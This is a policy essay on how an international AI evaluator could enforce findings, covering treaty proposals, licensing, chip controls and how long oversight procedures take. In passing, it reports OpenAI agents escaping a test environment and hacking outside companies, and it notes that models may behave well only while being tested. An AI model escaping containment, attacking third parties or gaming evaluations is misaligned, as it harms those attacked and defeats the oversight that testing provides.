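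### Proposals, from certificates to a treaty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The design borrows from the FATF and ICAO. To earn a certificate, a country would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The country's own regulator would inspect them, although a small country could ask the organisation to inspect on its behalf.

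Certified countries would penalise an uncertified country by refusing goods whose supply chains contain its AI and by refusing to sell it specialised chips. In the stricter version, a country must write both bans into its own law to get a certificate. Governments usually prefer that others bear the burden of punishing a violator. Here the punishment would happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the few very large markets left, others might follow and the strict version could collapse.

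"An IAEA for AI" is a vaguer idea with more famous supporters. OpenAI's leaders called for something like it in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA that year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The idea appeals because such a body would have inspectors with a legal right of entry.

Trager and colleagues object that inspectors who knew enough to judge a model would also learn a lot about how to build one. They add that the Security Council's permanent members all wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge. The comparison is also physically weak, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and making more of it takes a reactor, but anyone who has a trained model can copy the file.

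The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

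The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that took about nine times as much computing at the start.

An Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would govern the agreement. Both would have to consent to every decision, including each challenge inspection. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, which no state can do alone under the chemical weapons treaty. To compensate, the draft protects each country's own intelligence gathering. It also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what a hidden model could do. Penalties escalate from diplomacy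 and sanctions to unspecified steps to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not yet exist and suggest reaching it in stages.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted governments to prepare these tools but not to use them yet.

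In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and proposed an American law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI*.

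David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies write the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. He had already argued in September that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is true of any one company, but each expects its rivals to carry on if it stops. The worry about capture also comes from the left. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

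The charge is partly justified. Audits cost a small company proportionally more, and the companies that already host evaluators will have the most influence over what evaluators do. But the wait would most hurt companies whose models already speed up their own research, including Anthropic. If several governments funded the evaluator and no company chose its thresholds or staff, that would address much of the remaining concern.

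### Seven sources of leverage

An international evaluator could use seven kinds of leverage. The table shows who would have to agree to each one, who could stop it and how quickly it would work.

| Source of leverage | Who must consent | Who can block it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer that gives access | The developer, by refusing access or demanding redactions | Days to weeks after testing |
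| Duty to reply | The developer, or a legislature that imposes the duty | Nobody, once it exists | About two months |
| Referral to a political council | States, by treaty | Any state with a veto, or its ally | Months to years |
| Suspension of membership benefits | States, by treaty, and then a large majority | A minority of members | About a year |
| National licences | Each country's legislature | The developer's home government; courts can delay | Days to weeks |
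| Market-access conditions | Governments of large markets | Any large market that stays out | Months |
| Chips and cloud computing | The United States and a few other suppliers | Any main supplier, above all the United States | A day for cloud access; a year or more for chips |

Publishing findings requires less agreement than any other form of leverage. Meta's Oversight Board has shown its limits, since companies readily fix faults they never intended but are less willing to change what they chose to do. An evaluator may also lack reliable findings to publish, because a developer can withhold the model, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Publication can also advertise a dangerous capability, a problem nuclear inspectors seldom face. If an evaluator announces that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, some readers will take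 that as a warning, but others will see a reason to use the model.

Requiring developers to reply to findings would set a deadline and create a public record. Meta has marked Oversight Board recommendations as complete after dropping the Board's tests for completion, so the evaluator should keep the right to say whether a developer has met its recommendations. California's law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk would make a false reply risky, but not the usual evasion, which is a promise to study the matter.

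The obvious precedent for referral is the IAEA, which can report violations to the UN Security Council. A council in which the United States and China had vetoes could not act against either of them, and without vetoes neither would be likely to join. An AI body could also suspend members from benefits such as shared safety research, help with testing and access to monitored computing. A country that relied on these might change its conduct to keep them, but the countries with the strongest AI companies need them least. They might care more about a seat on the governing board, as Russia does at the OPCW. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does.

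National licences are much stronger, because a regulator that must approve a model can refuse. The EU and China already have part of what a licensing system needs. But a developer could move the work to a country without a licensing law or, if the law covered only sales, keep using the model privately. Military work is also often exempt. The EU's AI Act excludes systems meant only for military, defence or national security purposes, and similar exemptions recur across the countries that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers.

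Market-access conditions have the best record of the seven, since banks made grey-listing costly without any vote on penalties. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of treaties, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But AI is harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane. A customs officer can't see which model wrote the software in a washing machine, and a customer can reach a banned chatbot through a server in another country. An exporting country might also complain to the WTO. An American complaint against the EU would probably stall, because the EU could block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. A Chinese complaint could lead to a binding ruling, because China and the EU have both joined the interim appeal arrangement.

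### Chips and cloud computing

A few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train leading models, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted chipmaking equipment. Governments therefore already know how to use chip restrictions as a penalty.

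The restrictions have hindered Chinese developers without stopping them. Nvidia responded to the first rules with a slower chip, the H800, that complied with them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these, although Washington had banned their sale to China by then. A restricted developer can also smuggle chips, rent them through a cloud company abroad, buy from Huawei, or find training methods that need fewer chips.

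Chips that a company already owns keep working for years, so a ban on chip sales mostly affects its future models. A cloud provider can close a customer's account in a day, and Trager and colleagues propose forbidding data centres from serving unlicensed developers. This rule would have little effect on a company that owns its data centres, as Google does, but many smaller developers rent computing power.

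A chip ban also costs the supplier money, unlike a bank's decision to drop a small country. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei wants to keep the export controls, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against them all year, according to Parekh. An evaluator could not count on a chip ban if the supplier's government was willing to waive it for a share of the revenue.

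### One finding, four developers

Suppose governments agree that a model is dangerous if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The evaluator tests a new model with its safeguards on and off, and the model crosses the threshold both times. The consequences depend on where the developer is and what it has already done.

In a country with a licensing law, the regulator receives the finding and suspends the licence within days. The developer loses its customers there, adds better safeguards and asks for a new test. It may go to court, but it cannot sell the model there in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. This is the best of the four outcomes, but it leaves two gaps. Other countries have to act on the finding themselves, and the company may keep using the model internally, perhaps to build a more capable successor. Amodei's wait is meant to close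 the second gap.

A developer in a country that denies access is a harder case, because the evaluator can report only that it was unable to test the model. Governments would have to agree beforehand that denying access counts as a failure, as the IAEA's Board decided in North Korea's case and as the MIRI draft does for unauthorised training. Other countries could then close their markets and stop selling chips, though a company that sells mostly at home would lose little.

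A government may refuse access for reasons other than guilt. It may worry that inspectors might pass its company's methods to a rival. It may also worry that a list of its data centres could be used to choose targets, since the MIRI draft foresees countries acting together to disrupt forbidden projects, and Iran's enrichment plants were bombed after years of inspection. The evaluator could address the first worry by offering tests inside the country, on computers that the host controls, but it cannot promise safety from attack.

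If the developer is based in a country with a veto, referral achieves nothing unless that country's government agrees. The EU could withdraw an American company's model from its market, but the United States might respond with tariffs, as it has in other trade disputes. The most useful recipients of the finding would be American state regulators, customers, insurers and shareholders. California could fine the company, but not by enough to matter to a leading developer. Similarly, foreign governments could exclude a Chinese company from their markets, but only Beijing could close its very large home market.

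The fourth developer has already released its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can now run the model, and people with modest skills can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Even if the developer accepts the finding at once and takes down the files, people will still be using copies. Hosting sites and cloud companies could refuse to carry the model, which would make it less convenient to get but would not remove existing copies.

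Once a model's weights are public, a finding helps only as a warning. Banks and hospitals can repair the weaknesses that the model exploits, and regulators can insist on testing the developer's next model before its release. Any licence therefore has to come before the weights are released. Licensing need not mean banning open models, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban (Willison, 2026). A test would delay every open release, though, and the delay would affect smaller developers most.

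### Procedures measured in model releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about one model every three months. Some were modest updates, and bigger steps take longer. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. The table uses the three-month interval to show how many new models one company could release during an oversight procedure.

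| Procedure | Time taken | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's deadline for answering a recommendation | 2 months | Fewer than 1 |
| American downgrade of Mexico's aviation regulator, from the start of the reassessment | 7 months | 2 |
| OPCW suspension of Syria, from the first report that blamed it | 12 months | 4 |
| First UN sanctions on Iran, from the finding of non-compliance | 15 months | 5 |
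| EU fine on X, from the opening of the case | 24 months | 8 |
| WTO dispute with an appeal, plus the usual time to comply | 38 months | About 13 |
| First UN sanctions on North Korea, from the first finding | 13½ years | 54 |

Even at the slower estimate of one big step a year, the Security Council would have acted on Iran's model after a better one had replaced it. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, 15 months bring about as much progress as 30 used to. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

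A slow procedure matters most when the accused may carry on in the meantime. Governments that lose WTO cases therefore gain from every month of delay. If a developer needs approval before release, delay hurts the developer instead, so the company has good reason to send the evaluator everything it asks for. Amodei's waiting period would work the same way. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

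Requiring approval before release would shift pressure onto the evaluator. Every week of testing would cost developers money, so they would push for short tests that a model might pass by luck. An evaluator with few staff could delay the whole industry, which would tempt governments to approve models without adequate testing. Governments could respond faster to a bad result by agreeing on the consequences in advance, as the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal did with its snapback clause.

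### Findings for others to enforce

One modest option is for the evaluator to supply findings and leave enforcement to national regulators, buyers and chip suppliers.

The first argument for this is that governments that would never let an international body close a company might let it publish test results. Each government could decide what a result means under its own law, and no council would have to vote on a penalty. A regulator in Ottawa or Tokyo that lacks the staff to test a model could rely on the evaluator's work and act the next day. Trager and colleagues add that national regulators can keep the most sensitive details at home. A small group of countries could also begin without waiting for the rest. Aviation safety already works in roughly this way.

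However, the arrangement may destroy the access it depends on. Companies let AISI and METR in partly because a bad result does them little harm. If the same result could shut a company out of the European market, its lawyers would advise it to show testers as little as possible, and only a law that penalised refusal would change that advice. The EU has such a law. The United States does not, and its approach, as Basu summed up the White House accord of September 2026, leaves companies to police themselves. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the president can veto a bill.

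Test results are also too uncertain for automatic penalties. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was too uncertain to settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A chip supplier should not cut off a customer over a measurement like that, and a court probably would not uphold the decision. The FATF handles doubtful cases with two lists and a plan for getting off them. An AI evaluator would need something similar, with a warning level that leads to more tests and a much higher level that closes markets.

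Buyers may be the greatest difficulty, because a company that gives up the most capable model may fall behind its competitors. Many danger thresholds measure ability, which is what customers pay for. Some intelligence services would want a model more after learning that it could break into networks. Buyers would therefore enforce findings that a model is unreliable more willingly than findings that it is dangerous, because they have their own reasons to avoid unreliable models. Insurers might be more dependable, because they pay for the damage and do not use the model.

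The modest role seems realistic for developers in countries with licensing laws and for those that need foreign customers or rented computing. That would cover a large share of the world's AI companies, but it might not cover the ones that matter most, because the most advanced models come from two countries.

### If the United States and China do not agree

The strongest case for pessimism starts from the gap between the United States and China in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American officials can use such estimates to argue against enforcing a finding at home. If the United States won't restrict its own companies, European regulators must either ignore the finding or risk a trade war over it, and China has no reason to restrict its companies either.

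Control over chip exports would not solve the problem. The United States would be the main enforcer, and its companies would gain the most from a penalty on China. Beijing would see any further restriction as part of its rivalry with the United States, whatever the evaluator had found. China also has less to lose from new restrictions because it already faces restrictions on the best chips. The evaluator's supporters could more usefully offer chips in return for access, but that would need Washington's consent, and each side would be asking the other to give up an advantage first. Amodei's own plan calls for both cooperation with China and firm export controls.

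The US and Chinese governments have also taken different positions on who should govern AI. In February 2026 the White House announced its "rejection of global governance" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Its stated purposes centre on cooperation and sharing the technology with poorer countries, and do not include inspecting Chinese companies. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), Xi Jinping says that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, but neither position commits anyone to accept an outsider's findings.

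Agreement might need less enforcement than pessimists assume. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence is so dangerous for both the United States and China that each would prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop too. A treaty would then hardly need penalties, and an evaluator would matter because it could provide that trust. The argument depends on both governments believing in the danger, and at present one of the two presidents does not.

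Another reply is that partial enforcement still has value. Keeping a dangerous model out of European hospitals and power companies protects them, even if it remains on sale in Texas. The same finding may help an American state regulator or a Chinese ministry that already wants to act but lacks evidence. But partial enforcement does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control, because a country's refusal to license such a model would not keep it out.

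The third reply is that the two governments have begun to talk. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. A more ambitious version would have each country test its own models against the same danger threshold and tell the other when a model crossed it. Neither side would have to admit a foreign inspector, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other's reports.
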